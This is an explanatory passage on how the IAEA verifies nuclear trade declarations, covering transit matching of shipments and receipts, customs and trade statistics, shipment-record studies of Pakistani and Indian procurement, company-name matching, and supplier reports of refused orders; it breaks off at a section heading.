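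By 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between countries. Gilligan and colleagues write that the software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers and 25% of the foreign ones. Newer rates are hard to find, and *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) still gives the same two percentages.

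The foreign rate is close to the 27% that the software achieved in 1984. The two sources may count transfers differently, but three decades of better computers don't seem to have helped much. The high domestic rate suggests that the problem is inconsistent names and codes. A national authority can make the plants that report through it use the same ones, but no such authority exists for two countries.

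Gilligan and colleagues do not say how many of the 500,000 transfers were foreign, so the number left for the analysts depends on what one assumes:

| Assumed foreign share | Domestic transfers the software cannot match | Foreign transfers the software cannot match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23,750 | 18,750 | 42,500 |
| 10% | 22,500 | 37,500 | 60,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 75,000 | 95,000 |

As a rough guide, Nardi reports that international transfers made up 9% of all inventory changes in the IAEA's database at the time, so they presumably made up a larger share of transfers alone. If they were 10% of all transfers in 2016, the analysts had about 240 international transfers to sort out every working day, or about 120 pairs if the shipper's and receiver's reports each count as a transfer. International transfers cause most of the failures once they exceed about 6% of all transfers.

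### Why honest reports disagree

Much of the difficulty in matching shipments with receipts comes from batch names. Nardi found that importers often did not know what the exporter had called a batch, or gave it a name that suited their own operations. According to Beacom, American importers must use the shipper's name for the batch, and if a factory has given it another name, the national system collects both for the IAEA.

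The importer may reweigh the cylinders and get a slightly different result from the shipper's. Gilligan and colleagues therefore want importers to report the shipper's figures first and send corrections afterwards. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) lists the gap between the two figures as a separate accounting item, the shipper/receiver difference.

This practice makes matching easier, but it makes a match weaker evidence. If country B copies country A's weight, the two figures will agree even if nobody in country B weighed the cylinders. Evidence of what arrived has to come from the later correction, or from inspectors who check the seals and measure the material themselves.

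Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do, perhaps because late reports, though common, often resolve without intervention, while a wrong entry stays wrong until someone corrects it. They warn against letting transfers stay open for "months, years, or even decades", since old cases are harder to resolve. Trying to be accurate can also cause delay. According to Hembree's *IAEA Reporting* (2016), the US government prefers to reconcile plants' figures before sending them to the IAEA, a step that takes one to three weeks for its annual inventory reports.

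Some reports become wrong after a state has sent them. In an Oak Ridge case for training discussions, a fictional state called Neptune reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship has turned back with mechanical trouble. Unless Neptune corrects its report, the IAEA will keep waiting for a receipt that won't come. Hembree also lists cancelled and redirected shipments among the sources of error in American reports.

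In another Oak Ridge case, Neptune gives the code of a foreign plant that has already closed. The most likely explanation is an outdated code, but the IAEA still has to ask where the uranium went. When Nardi wrote, exporters had to name only the country of destination, and the IAEA was considering giving all states its codes for individual plants. Naming the plant helps an analyst find the right receipt, but it also gives the exporter another chance to make a mistake.

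Hembree's list of American errors includes confusing depleted with enriched uranium. He also says US rules let plants report an average enrichment, which could cause a mismatch if the importer reports each cylinder separately. Another mistake is recording an export as an adjustment to the plant's own inventory, which removes the material from the plant's books without recording a shipment for the IAEA to match.

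Matching is also harder for transfers involving the five nuclear-weapon states, which report under commitments set out in an IAEA circular, INFCIRC/207. According to Nardi, these states were the shipper or receiver in most international transfers, so any inconsistency in their reporting affects much of the trade. Gilligan and colleagues describe cases where the shipper reports a transfer voluntarily and the receiver does not. The circular also requires fewer details than Code 10, so the software may have too little to compare even when both sides report.

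The amount of detail reported can vary within one country. Hembree lists five American facilities that the IAEA had selected under the US safeguards agreement, including an enrichment plant and three fuel factories. These facilities report every transaction. Once the IAEA and the government have agreed on detailed arrangements for a facility, that facility must also report the material's form and how it measured the material. Other American plants report only imports and exports, under INFCIRC/207. A foreign factory that buys from two American suppliers may therefore receive similar uranium with different paperwork.

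*Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) recommended that the nuclear-weapon states work out common reporting practices. The 2016 study went further and suggested revising the circular's thresholds. It cautioned that any change should still encourage these states to report, since stricter rules would do little good if they led to fewer reports.

### How states close open items

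The IAEA tells exporting and importing states which transfers it could not match. Every six months it sends each exporting state a statement of its transactions and marks those that have not been confirmed. Every quarter it sends importing states an import communication listing the shipments that other governments have reported sending to them.

Suppose the double error in Nardi's illustration affects the four cylinders from country A. A clerk in country A enters the code for country X as the destination. The factory in country B then renames the batch and reports its own figure for the weight.

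| Field | Country A's report | Country B's report | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipper | A | A | A |
| Receiver | X | B | B |
| Batch name | K417 | F-08 | K417 |
| Cylinders | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uranium | 6,000 kg | 5,998 kg | 6,000 kg |
| Date | Left 12 March | Arrived 20 April | Both dates unchanged |

The software finds no receipt in country X's reports. Country B's receipt is in the database, but nothing in country A's report connects the shipment to it. The next import communication to country X lists batch K417, and officials there reply that they never received it. On paper, this looks alarming because 9.6 effective kilograms of uranium have left one country and the supposed buyer denies having them.

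Country A meanwhile learns from the half-yearly statement that the shipment is still unconfirmed. Its officials call the enrichment plant, find the factory's address on the shipping papers and correct the code. An analyst can now match the shipment and receipt by hand, because both records show the same two countries, the same number of cylinders and almost the same weight. If country B also adds the name K417 and enters the shipper's weight, recording the missing two kilograms as a shipper/receiver difference, the software can match them automatically.

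A government that wanted to hide the uranium would receive the same import communication and, as with equipment, could copy the exporter's account into a late receipt. But it would also have to say where the material was, and inspectors could go there and check. The list is therefore more useful for making it hard to keep denying the purchase than for catching a false receipt from documents alone.

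National officials at Oak Ridge's 2016 meeting complained that the lists did not explain clearly enough why an item was open. They wanted the IAEA to identify the fault in each case so that they could correct how they reported, not just the single entry. This would mean more work for the IAEA for a few months but less matching by hand later.

### Attempts to raise the match rate

The meeting also recommended that each national authority have one email address for questions about matching, which stays the same when staff change, and know whom to call at its main trading partners. The authority's software should catch errors before a report goes to the IAEA. Participants also wanted the IAEA to build a secure web portal where states could resolve discrepancies directly with one another.

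They also suggested that the IAEA publish the number of unmatched transfers by country in its annual safeguards report. This would give governments a reason to spend money on the tedious work of matching records. However, countries that trade more would have more unmatched transfers, so the IAEA would need to publish rates as well as totals.

The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is limited. They came from a two-day meeting of ten invited representatives of the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom (the EU's nuclear inspectorate). Nobody had measured how much each change would raise the match rate. The participants came from places with well-staffed nuclear authorities, so some of their advice may be hard to follow elsewhere.

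Another Oak Ridge proposal was to match shipments with receipts by container number. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, note that the IAEA encouraged importers to report the shipper's batch name, with mixed success, but did not require container numbers. A factory that renames a batch has no reason to renumber the cylinders. If both reports had included the four cylinder numbers, an analyst could have connected K417 with F-08 despite the wrong country code. This works only while the material stays in the same containers, so both sides would have to record the numbers before the factory empties the cylinders.

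*Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) uses records of past American shipments to identify the factors that decide whether a match succeeds. According to the paper, the United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s. An exporter with this much data could find out, for example, whether most of its failed matches involve a few customers that always rename their batches. If so, contacting those customers might improve matching more than new software at the International Atomic Energy Agency would.

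A 2019 prototype by Frazar and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States uses a distributed ledger, a shared database in which nobody can change an old entry without others noticing. States would post each shipment and receipt as it happened instead of sending monthly reports, and the software would look for a match immediately.

The prototype grades each match instead of only accepting or rejecting it. A shipment and a receipt become candidates if the batch name, the element and the accounting areas agree. The software then calculates:

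score = 1 − mass penalty − time penalty − items penalty

A score of 1 means a complete match. The penalties grow with the differences in weight, dates and number of items, and users can decide how much each one counts. They can also set tolerances for weights and dates. The date tolerance was initially 60 days. If country B had used the name K417 but reported its own weight, the 39 days in transit would have incurred no penalty, and the two missing kilograms would probably have incurred a very small one.

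If the score falls below a threshold, the software marks the pair as a partial match and shows the penalties. This is more useful than reporting a simple failure, because an inspector needs to ask different questions about a missing cylinder than about a slow ship.

The prototype did not show that a ledger would raise the IAEA's match rate. The team tested it on simulated reports and left out cases where a factory splits, combines or renames batches after they arrive. A software limitation also required every state to have access to the others' records, which the team considered unworkable under current safeguards.

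Frazar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software could also provide immediate matching and graded scores. Only the tamper-evident record needs a ledger, and Oak Ridge did not identify tampering as a cause of failure. The prototype still requires identical batch names before it calculates a score, so it would reject K417 and F-08 without comparing their weights.

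## Checking declarations against customs and trade data

A legal shipment of nuclear goods creates customs records in addition to any report that a government sends to the IAEA. The seller declares the goods to customs on export, and the buyer declares them on import. Governments collect this information for their own purposes, and *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, distinguishes such information from what governments submit to international authorities for non-proliferation.

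Customs data matter most for dual-use goods, which nobody has to report to the IAEA. They also help check the declarations that governments do make, since a safeguards authority may overlook a sale that customs officers recorded. They help less against deliberate deception, because a company that misleads its government about an export can put the same false description on its customs form.

The IAEA set up a unit for trade and technology analysis in 2004, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has helped it find and assess trade data since 2007. *Understanding nuclear trade*, a 2010 paper by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, says the data help the IAEA verify states' import and export declarations and look for activities that states should have declared. The data also contribute to state evaluation, the IAEA's continuing review of everything it knows about a state's nuclear activities.

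### What customs authorities publish

Trade data come in two forms. Transactional data are close to the original customs declarations, with a record for each shipment. Statistical data add up the shipments of one class of goods between two countries.

| | Transactional data | Statistical data |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Date of the shipment | A month or a year |
| Goods | Customs code, often with a description in the trader's words | Customs code |
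| Amount | Value and quantity of the shipment | Total value and total quantity |
| Places | Countries, sometimes ports | Reporting country and partner country |
| Companies | Often the sender, the receiver or both | None |
| Usual source | Private companies, by subscription | International bodies and statistical offices, often free |

Trade statistics cover most of the world. In 2010 the United Nations database, Comtrade, had annual figures from 150 reporting countries, and the EU's Comext had monthly figures on European trade going back to 1995. The coverage has gaps, such as Taiwan, for which the UN publishes no statistics. Analysts instead use the category "Asia, not elsewhere specified", which CEPII, a French institute that studies the world economy, considers a reliable substitute.

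Transactional data are much patchier, because each government decides whether to release them. The 2010 paper mapped countries with between one and 14 years of records, but for Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States it found only import records. *Estimation of trade flows related to export-controlled dual-use items* (Versino and Cojazzi, 2011) reported that no transactional data were available for any of the EU's 27 members. An analyst looking for a single German export therefore has to search the import records of the buyer's country, if that country publishes them. Governments also sometimes withdraw data or remove the most useful fields.

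Confidentiality rules also remove some of the statistics. In the EU and several other countries, statistical offices treat a figure as confidential if someone could use it to identify a company or work out the value of a single shipment. If only one company in a country makes flow-forming machines and it exports two in a year, the published total would reveal that company's sales, so the office may hide the product or the destination. These rules affect specialised goods with few manufacturers more than they affect shoes or wheat, and much nuclear equipment is specialised. The buyer's country may still publish its own figure for the same trade, which is one reason to check both countries' statistics.

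### From a listed item to a customs code

Annex II and the suppliers' control lists describe goods by their technical features, but customs data use the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains. The HS divides all traded goods into about 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code. Each further pair of digits narrows the category. Chapter 90 includes measuring instruments, heading 9026 covers instruments that measure liquids and gases, and subheading 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure. Countries can add digits to subdivide the groups further, and the EU uses ten digits in total.

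An analyst who wants to find trade in a listed item must first decide which codes traders are likely to use for it. One item may fall under several codes, and one code may cover several items along with many goods that are on no list. This overlap is hard to avoid. The EU's list of dual-use goods alone had 2,231 entries in 2011, many of which differ from ordinary products only in a measurement, such as precision or purity, that customs officers rarely need to know to charge the right duty.

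The European Commission publishes a correlation table that links its dual-use list to customs codes. The Joint Research Centre built a software tool, The Big Table, that combines this table with others. It contains Annex II, both Nuclear Suppliers Group lists, the EU list, the Harmonized System and the goods list that the UN once used to review exports to Iraq. It also contains handbooks that describe how manufacturers make the items and what they look like. An analyst can search for an item by name, read its definition and see the matching entries in the other documents.

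Experts made some of the links by comparing two documents directly. The software derives the rest by joining links end to end:

list A → list B and list B → customs codes, so list A → customs codes

For instance, pressure transducers are item 3.A.7 on the suppliers' dual-use list and item 2B230 on the EU list. The EU's table links 2B230 to HS 9026.20, so an analyst can use the software to get from 3.A.7 to that code even if nobody has compared the suppliers' list with the Harmonized System. This method also makes updates easier, because when a list changes, the experts only have to link the new version to the old one.

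The drawback of derived links is that they can multiply. If an Annex II entry corresponds to three entries on the EU list, and each of those leads to four codes, the analyst may end up with 12 codes, some of which have little to do with the original item. The tool therefore lets analysts attach notes on how useful a link is and how to narrow down the results. The tool can't show which code a trader actually chose, and a seller may choose an unexpected code by mistake or to avoid attention.

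### Filtering by price

Pressure transducers convert pressure into an electrical signal. Centrifuge plants use them to measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride, while chemical plants and semiconductor factories use them to control processes. Exporters need a licence for models that meet certain specifications, but the customs code for transducers, HS 9026.20, covers nearly everything that measures pressure in a liquid or gas. The digits the EU adds to this code separate electronic instruments from mechanical gauges, but not controlled models from ordinary ones.

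Versino and colleagues used price to tell them apart. They put the price of a controlled transducer at around 1,000 dollars, well above an ordinary gauge and well below the most sophisticated instruments. Trade data don't usually give a price, but an analyst can calculate the unit value:

unit value = total value ÷ number of items

The team took two years of monthly exports under HS 9026.20 from all countries to one unnamed buyer. Each data point gave the number of instruments one country sold to the buyer in one month and their total price. The team kept only the points with a unit value between 800 and 1,200 dollars. For example, a sale of 12 instruments for 11,400 dollars (950 dollars each) would pass this filter, but 300 instruments for 24,000 dollars (80 dollars each) would not. The team suggested that the remaining points might justify asking what the goods were. The example shows how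 the filter works, but not how often it finds a controlled transducer.

A problem with monthly statistics is that the unit value is an average, and the statistics don't show how much prices varied around it. Three invented months show what can happen:

| Exports in the month | Items | Value | Unit value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 controlled transducers at $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | Passes |
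| The same 10, with 490 gauges at $50 | 500 | $34,500 | $69 | Fails |
| 4 laboratory instruments at $4,000 and 16 gauges at $250 | 20 | $20,000 | $1,000 | Passes |

In the second month, the filter misses the transducers because the gauges are averaged in with them, and in the third it flags a month with no controlled transducers. The method works best on single shipments, or on statistics for months with very little trade, when the average is close to an actual price. However, confidentiality rules may remove the figure for a month with only one shipment.

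Prices also change over time, so an analyst today would have to update the 2010 range. A seller who knew the range could stay outside it by misstating the price or by putting cheap gauges on the same invoice.

### Comparing the flows with a declaration

For Annex II goods, an analyst can compare customs figures directly with the exporter's quarterly reports. Pressure transducers are dual-use goods, so there is no such report to compare. Instead, the analyst checks whether the country's declared activities include a plant that would need these instruments.

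Suppose country A reports exporting 2,000 kilograms of zirconium tubes for reactors to country B in a year. The analyst looks up the customs codes for zirconium and retrieves A's exports to B under those codes. If the customs total is 3,500 kilograms, the extra 1,500 kilograms are weak evidence of undeclared exports, because the codes also cover zirconium goods for other industries. For dual-use goods in general, Versino and Cojazzi describe the trade under the matching codes as an upper bound on the trade in listed items.

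A customs total of 1,200 kilograms would be harder to explain, because the customs data should include all 2,000 kilograms that A reported, and 800 are missing. The exporter may have declared some tubes under the code for reactor parts, or the statistical office may have withheld a figure. The dates may also differ, since an export report can give an estimated date. A's government can check each of these explanations against the licences and shipping papers.

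A customs total below the declared amount therefore contradicts the declaration unless someone can explain the difference, but a total above it does not show whether the exporter left anything out. This is a problem for the IAEA, which cares more about unreported exports than about exports that a government reported but customs did not record. To look for unreported exports, the analyst has to narrow the surplus by unit value, trade in related goods or the names on individual shipments.

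Trade statistics can also help the IAEA judge a country's industry as a whole. In Versino, Marinova and colleagues (2018), in *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities*, analysts from the IAEA and the Joint Research Centre describe a measure called revealed comparative advantage, or RCA. For imports, it can be written as:

RCA = (the good's share of the country's imports) ÷ (the good's share of world trade)

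If a country spends 0.03% of its import bill on zirconium, and zirconium makes up 0.005% of world trade, its RCA is 6. A fuel factory would explain this, and a large chemical industry might too. If the country has declared no fuel factory and has few chemical plants, the figure is worth investigating. The measure is too coarse to detect a laboratory that buys a few kilograms.

### How often a code means nuclear trade

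The Joint Research Centre and American national laboratories publish charts of trade under selected codes. The latest edition, *Nuclear Trade Atlas* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, May 2026), shows trade by country and by commodity, using data from 2020 to 2024 (Joint Research Centre, *Nuclear Trade Atlas Data 2020-2024*). It acknowledges that the codes also cover goods with no nuclear use.

To choose the codes for an earlier edition, Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, estimated how likely trade under each code was to be nuclear:

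P(nuclear | HS) = P(nuclear | NSG) × P(NSG | HS)

P(NSG | HS) is the share of trade under the code that meets a description on a Nuclear Suppliers Group list. P(nuclear | NSG) is the share of goods meeting the description that buyers use for nuclear purposes. Trade control specialists estimated the first share, and nuclear specialists estimated the second. Both estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The formula leaves out unlisted goods that end up in nuclear plants, so it slightly understates the total.

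Only 17 commodities made the cut:

| Relevance | Commodities |
|---|---|
| Highest | Uranium ore and concentrate; natural uranium; enriched uranium and plutonium; reactors and their parts; unused fuel elements |
| High | Thorium ore and concentrate; heavy water; beryllium |
| Medium | Depleted uranium and thorium; zirconium; machinery for separating isotopes |
| Low | Radioactive elements and isotopes; irradiated fuel elements; nickel powder; tungsten articles; tantalum articles; high-purity magnesium |

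Machinery for separating isotopes does not rank at the top, even though enrichment is its best-known use. This is presumably because traders declare other equipment under the same code. The atlas does not include pressure transducers.

The ranking shows that the codes are most reliable for uranium, plutonium and reactors, which governments already report, and least reliable for dual-use goods, where the IAEA most needs another source.

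A small example shows how many false alarms to expect. Suppose 1,000 shipments a year fall under a code, 5% of them are listed items, and buyers use 10% of the listed items for nuclear purposes. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or five shipments for nuclear use. Suppose also that a price filter keeps 90% of the listed items and 10% of everything else, and that nuclear buyers pay the same prices as other buyers of listed items.

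| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items for nuclear use | 5 | 4.5 |
| Listed items for other uses | 45 | 40.5 |
| Other goods | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |
| Share for nuclear use | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The filter cuts the work to about a seventh and loses little of the nuclear trade. Even so, about 97% of the 140 remaining shipments have nothing to do with a nuclear programme, and some of the others may be going to a power station that the buyer has openly declared. Writing to a government about each shipment would be a mistake for the IAEA. An analyst would do better to use the result as a reason to look first at satellite images, scientific papers or the same buyer's other purchases.

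### When the two countries' figures differ

Most trade appears in two sets of national statistics, because the seller's country counts it as an export and the buyer's country counts it as an import. These paired figures are called mirror statistics. If X is the exporter's figure and M the importer's, one way to express the relative gap is:

gap = (M − X) ÷ ((M + X) ÷ 2)

The gap between the exporter's and importer's reported values is zero if the figures agree, and plus or minus 200% if only one country reports the trade. CEPII writes that the two values are "virtually never identical". An important reason is that countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Countries may also put the same goods under different codes, and exporters do not always know where their goods will end up.

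Honest countries can easily report different values for the same shipment. In a hypothetical example, an exporter sells goods worth $1 million, and freight and insurance add 6%.

| What happens | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only freight and insurance differ | $1,000,000 | $1,060,000 | +5.8% |
| A fifth of the goods arrive after New Year | $1,000,000 | $848,000 | −16.5% |
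| The importer puts a tenth of the goods under another code | $1,000,000 | $954,000 | −4.7% |
| The exporter records 30% as going to a country on the route | $700,000 | $1,060,000 | +40.9% |
| The importer reports nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | −200% |

When a tenth of the goods are recorded under the wrong code, the gap is smaller than freight alone would produce, because the two effects work in opposite directions. A small gap therefore does not prove that both countries recorded the trade correctly. Comparing weights instead of values removes the effect of freight charges but not the other causes of a gap.

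Economists have worked on these gaps for reasons unrelated to safeguards. CEPII's BACI database replaces each pair of figures with a single estimate. Gaulier and Zignago (2010) explain the method in *BACI*. They first estimate freight and insurance costs with a regression, which relates the observed ratio of import to export values to the product's typical unit value and to "gravity" variables such as the distance between the countries, and subtract these costs from the import figure. They then measure how far each country's figures usually differ from its partners', and give less weight to countries with larger differences.

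Suppose the exporter reports 1,000,000 dollars and the importer's figure is 800,000 dollars after correcting for freight. If the exporter's figure is weighted at 75% based on its reporting record, the reconciled value is 950,000 dollars. This is sensible for an economist who needs one number, but it removes the 200,000-dollar discrepancy that might be worth investigating when checking declarations.

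The Nuclear Trade Atlas uses BACI, so it is useful for seeing who trades with whom but not for finding disagreements between importers' and exporters' figures. Finding those requires the original figures in Comtrade. BACI also gives quantities in tonnes rather than numbers of items, so the price filter for pressure transducers can't be applied to it. It records only flows above zero, so a missing entry can mean either that there was no trade or that neither country reported any.

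Its figures can also change. CEPII updates the database every January, most recently in January 2026, before many countries have finished reporting the previous year's trade. A flow that only one country has reported in the first version may be reported by the other a year later. Most one-sided entries for the latest year therefore reflect late reporting and are not in themselves grounds for suspicion.

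The OECD also publishes a balanced dataset, and its procedure helps show where the gaps come from. Before reconciling the two figures, its statisticians correct wrong codes, assign confidential trade to the most likely products and partners, put imports and exports on the same valuation, and trace re-exports back to the countries that made the goods. These steps alone reduce the gaps substantially, so statisticians can model many of the causes of disagreement without assuming that anyone lied.

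Re-exports are the hardest of these causes for the IAEA to dismiss. A German pump on its way to Pakistan may appear in German statistics as an export to the United Arab Emirates and in Pakistani statistics as an import from Germany. A dealer who stocks pumps in Dubai and sells them across the region would produce this pattern, but so would a buyer who used Dubai to hide the destination from the German licensing authority. The IAEA cannot tell the two apart from national totals, so its next step is to look at the companies.

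### Shipment records from Pakistan and India

The most detailed public example is *Trick of the Trade* (Margolin and Bukharin, 2020), published by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. The study used shipment records to find companies that might be buying for the nuclear programmes of Pakistan and India. Both states have nuclear weapons and are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has no full declaration from either to check. The study instead tested how much of a known programme's purchasing an outsider can find in commercial data.

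For Pakistan, the researchers had more than four million shipment records. They started with companies on the American or Japanese government's public list of restricted buyers and expanded the search from there.

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Pakistani companies known to have bought for nuclear plants outside safeguards | 55 |
| Foreign companies that had shipped goods to at least one of them | 955 |
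| Foreign companies that had shipped goods to two or more | 33 |
| Other Pakistani customers of those 33 whose trade resembled that of the known buyers | 46 |

About a third of the 33 suppliers were in mainland China, 18% were in Hong Kong, and 9% were in the United Arab Emirates. Hong Kong companies sent only about 1.5% of the shipments to the known and suspected buyers. But 73% of those shipments came from companies the researchers identified as central suppliers to either the known or the suspected buyers. Such concentration helps an investigator, because a few sellers would account for most of the trade.

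The 46 companies are only leads. Margolin and Bukharin say they looked for risk rather than violations because they had no access to export licences. Buying from the same supplier as a restricted company is weak evidence on its own, especially if the supplier sells common electronics. The researchers also considered the goods, addresses and corporate connections, which strengthens some cases. But the study does not establish how many of the 46 bought anything for the nuclear programme, so nobody can calculate the method's error rate from it.

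India has few companies on restricted lists, so the researchers started instead with more than 40,000 public tenders in which Indian nuclear plants had invited bids or awarded contracts. From these they identified 222 companies that had worked for at least one of seven plants outside safeguards, including 86 that had worked for two or more (the report's summary gives 87). The 86 received 124,089 imports between January 2017 and July 2019, nearly 93% of them from companies in Nuclear Suppliers Group countries.

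The researchers then built their own table linking the suppliers' lists to customs codes. About 8% of the imports, or roughly 9,900 shipments, fell under one of those codes. A person would have had to read each record to find out how many of these shipments contained a controlled item, and the project did not have time for that.

Their case study of the Rare Materials Plant, which enriches uranium, shows how indirect the evidence can be. Seven of the plant's contractors imported goods worth about $51 million in the period, but the plant's known orders from them totaled only about $1.5 million. Most of the imports were therefore probably for other customers, and a contractor's business with the plant does not establish that a given shipment was meant for the plant.

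Combining trade records with tenders can narrow down where an import went. The researchers found nine shipments of nuclear-grade graphite gaskets from China to one Indian company in 2018. The shipments alone meant little, but tenders showed that the company had won 25 orders for gaskets for Indian nuclear plants between 2015 and 2019. Nine were for graphite-filled gaskets, and some of the orders were for reactors outside safeguards. This doesn't prove that the Chinese gaskets went to those reactors, but it is a reason to ask the seller whether they did.

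Even with more data, this approach could not find goods that smugglers kept away from customs, and it would still need a starting list of known buyers or plants. Margolin and Bukharin expect clandestine programmes to be much harder to detect than unknown companies in known programmes. This seriously limits the approach for the IAEA, which has to look for undeclared activities in countries with no known weapons programme.

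### Matching company names

All of this work depends on recognising the same company in different records. Traders abbreviate company names, misspell them and transliterate them from other alphabets in different ways. *Trick of the Trade* describes "fuzzy" searches, which accept names that are close but not identical. The researchers also standardised company names across dozens of files before comparing them.

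A simple way to measure closeness is to count the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

The invented company names Karimov Instruments and Kerimov Instruments differ by one character in 19, which gives a similarity of about 0.95. They could be two transliterations of the same company's name, or the names of two companies with different owners. An analyst can't tell which from the score, and has to look for a shared address, telephone number or director.

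Even rare mistakes are a problem when there are so many comparisons. Checking 55 names against four million records takes 220 million comparisons, so if the software wrongly accepts one pair in a million, it produces 220 false matches. A stricter threshold would miss more genuine matches, as happens with the IAEA's batch names.

This kind of search fails when a company uses an alias. Margolin and Bukharin found that a Hong Kong electronics company had sent at least 60 shipments in 2016 and 2017 to a Pakistani buyer called Integrated Solutions. Integrated Solutions is an alias of the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which the United States had put on its restricted list in 2014 for buying missile and drone technology. The two names have almost nothing in common, so only someone with a list of aliases would connect them. Addresses can sometimes help. The researchers converted the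 Pakistani addresses into map coordinates to find companies in the same place, although companies in one office building may be unrelated.

*The Nexus between Strategic Trade Controls and Safeguards* (Charatsis, Gastelum, Swanson and others, 2021) lists the matching of companies and of whole datasets among the open research challenges. It adds that safeguards specialists and export control specialists often work in isolation from each other, even though they rely partly on the same information.

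Two accurate records of one sale can name different companies, so better software would not solve every case. If an Annex II report names the manufacturer and the shipment record names only a dealer and a freight agent, an analyst who searches for the manufacturer will not find the shipment record.

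## Information from suppliers about orders and refusals

When a company turns down a suspicious order, nothing crosses a border, so customs has no record and the government has no export to report under Annex II. The only trace is in the company's correspondence, perhaps an emailed price request with a drawing attached. Since 2006 the IAEA has asked governments and manufacturers to share such enquiries voluntarily, along with details of exports that governments refused to license.

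### What an unfilled order can reveal

Governments with secret nuclear programmes look for purchases that nobody has to declare, so declared exports are usually ones the buyer was prepared to make openly. *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods* (Spector, 2016) concludes that Nuclear Suppliers Group members appear to have kept specially designed nuclear equipment away from Iran and North Korea. Both countries therefore turned to dual-use goods, including some just below the specifications at which an exporter normally needs a licence. No government would report such a sale to the IAEA, so a manufacturer's account of the buyer's enquiry may be the earliest sign of the programme.

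An enquiry can also be much more specific than a customs record. One customs code may cover thousands of kinds of magnet, but a buyer who wants a particular magnet has to give the manufacturer its dimensions and material. Sales staff may also notice unusual buying behaviour. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), a talk based on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes 15 methods that secret buyers used. Some paid up to 50% above the market price, and some hid one critical component in a long list of useless material.

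Other methods worked because each seller saw only its own part of the business. Pakistan, Iraq and Iran often sent two or three agents or front companies to buy the same product. Iraq also split its purchases into orders too small to trigger export controls. It expected that a Western government that blocked one order would not investigate thoroughly enough to find the others, and according to Fitzpatrick it was usually right. An organisation that collects the enquiries many companies receive has a better chance of finding the other orders.

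Suppose a programme needs 1,000 magnets of an unusual size. Three front companies each write to two manufacturers, all six in different countries. Each manufacturer sees one letter from a trading company it has never heard of. An analyst with all six letters can infer from the repeated size that they probably come from one customer. But the letters ask for 6,000 magnets in total, six times what the programme needs, so the analyst cannot estimate its needs by simply adding up enquiries, as they could with imports.

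Buyers may exaggerate a quantity to interest the seller, or ask for a price with no firm plan to buy. An enquiry is therefore good evidence of what someone wanted, but not of how much they wanted or whether they got it.

The IAEA can learn about failed purchases from government records and from companies' own files. A government has a record when it refuses a company's licence application, but if the company ignores the customer instead of applying, there may be no record outside its own files. Tarvainen (2009), in *Unfair Trade*, argues that companies control exports more selectively when they refuse orders because of an identified risk and don't just check the goods against a list. As a result, the most careful companies generate few official refusals, and the IAEA would miss many of their best leads if it collected only government records.

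### The trade analysis unit and its outreach

The IAEA created its Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit in November 2004, after the exposure of Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network and its deliveries to Libya. Tarvainen, who headed the unit, writes that the IAEA had earlier picked up weak indications in Libya but did not know whether they mattered. Safeguards focused on facilities and individual states, while the network operated across many countries.

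The unit brings together all the IAEA's information on procurement networks. It investigates known networks, looks for unknown ones and keeps records of past cases, since a trading company that appears in an enquiry today may have appeared in another country's file ten years earlier.

The IAEA's outreach programme began in 2006. Staff invite individual governments to share information, on the assumption that a secret nuclear programme has to buy some sensitive goods on the open market and leaves traces when it does. By 2009 several governments were reporting refused exports and enquiries that their companies had not filled. The staff had asked the committee of 2005–2007 to support a request to all member states for this information, but the committee agreed on nothing, so the outreach programme relies on separate arrangements with willing governments.

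Some of the information comes through governments, but the IAEA has also approached selected manufacturers of sensitive dual-use products, which some governments were reluctant to allow. Fitzpatrick explains that, for confidentiality reasons, the IAEA does not share damaging information about a customer with governments, even when it would help them decide on a licence. Even if four manufacturers have reported the same trading company, another country could still approve a sale to it without a warning from the IAEA.

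The IAEA's confidentiality is a drawback for governments that share information with it, but would be hard to relax. A state that provides a company's correspondence in confidence may stop if the details reach that company's foreign competitors. Disclosing an unproven suspicion could also ruin an honest trader. Fitzpatrick suggests that the IAEA coordinate with government agencies that already run their own industry programmes, which could help both the IAEA and the agencies without disclosing the IAEA's files.

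The IAEA agrees on confidentiality with the participating states. More generally, in the General Conference resolution *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024), IAEA member states urge the Director General to protect classified safeguards information with "the highest vigilance". Documents do sometimes leak. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) was for official use only, but it later appeared on the blog Arms Control Law. Its passage on procurement enquiries gives only totals and so did not expose any supplier.

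### From an enquiry to a question for the state

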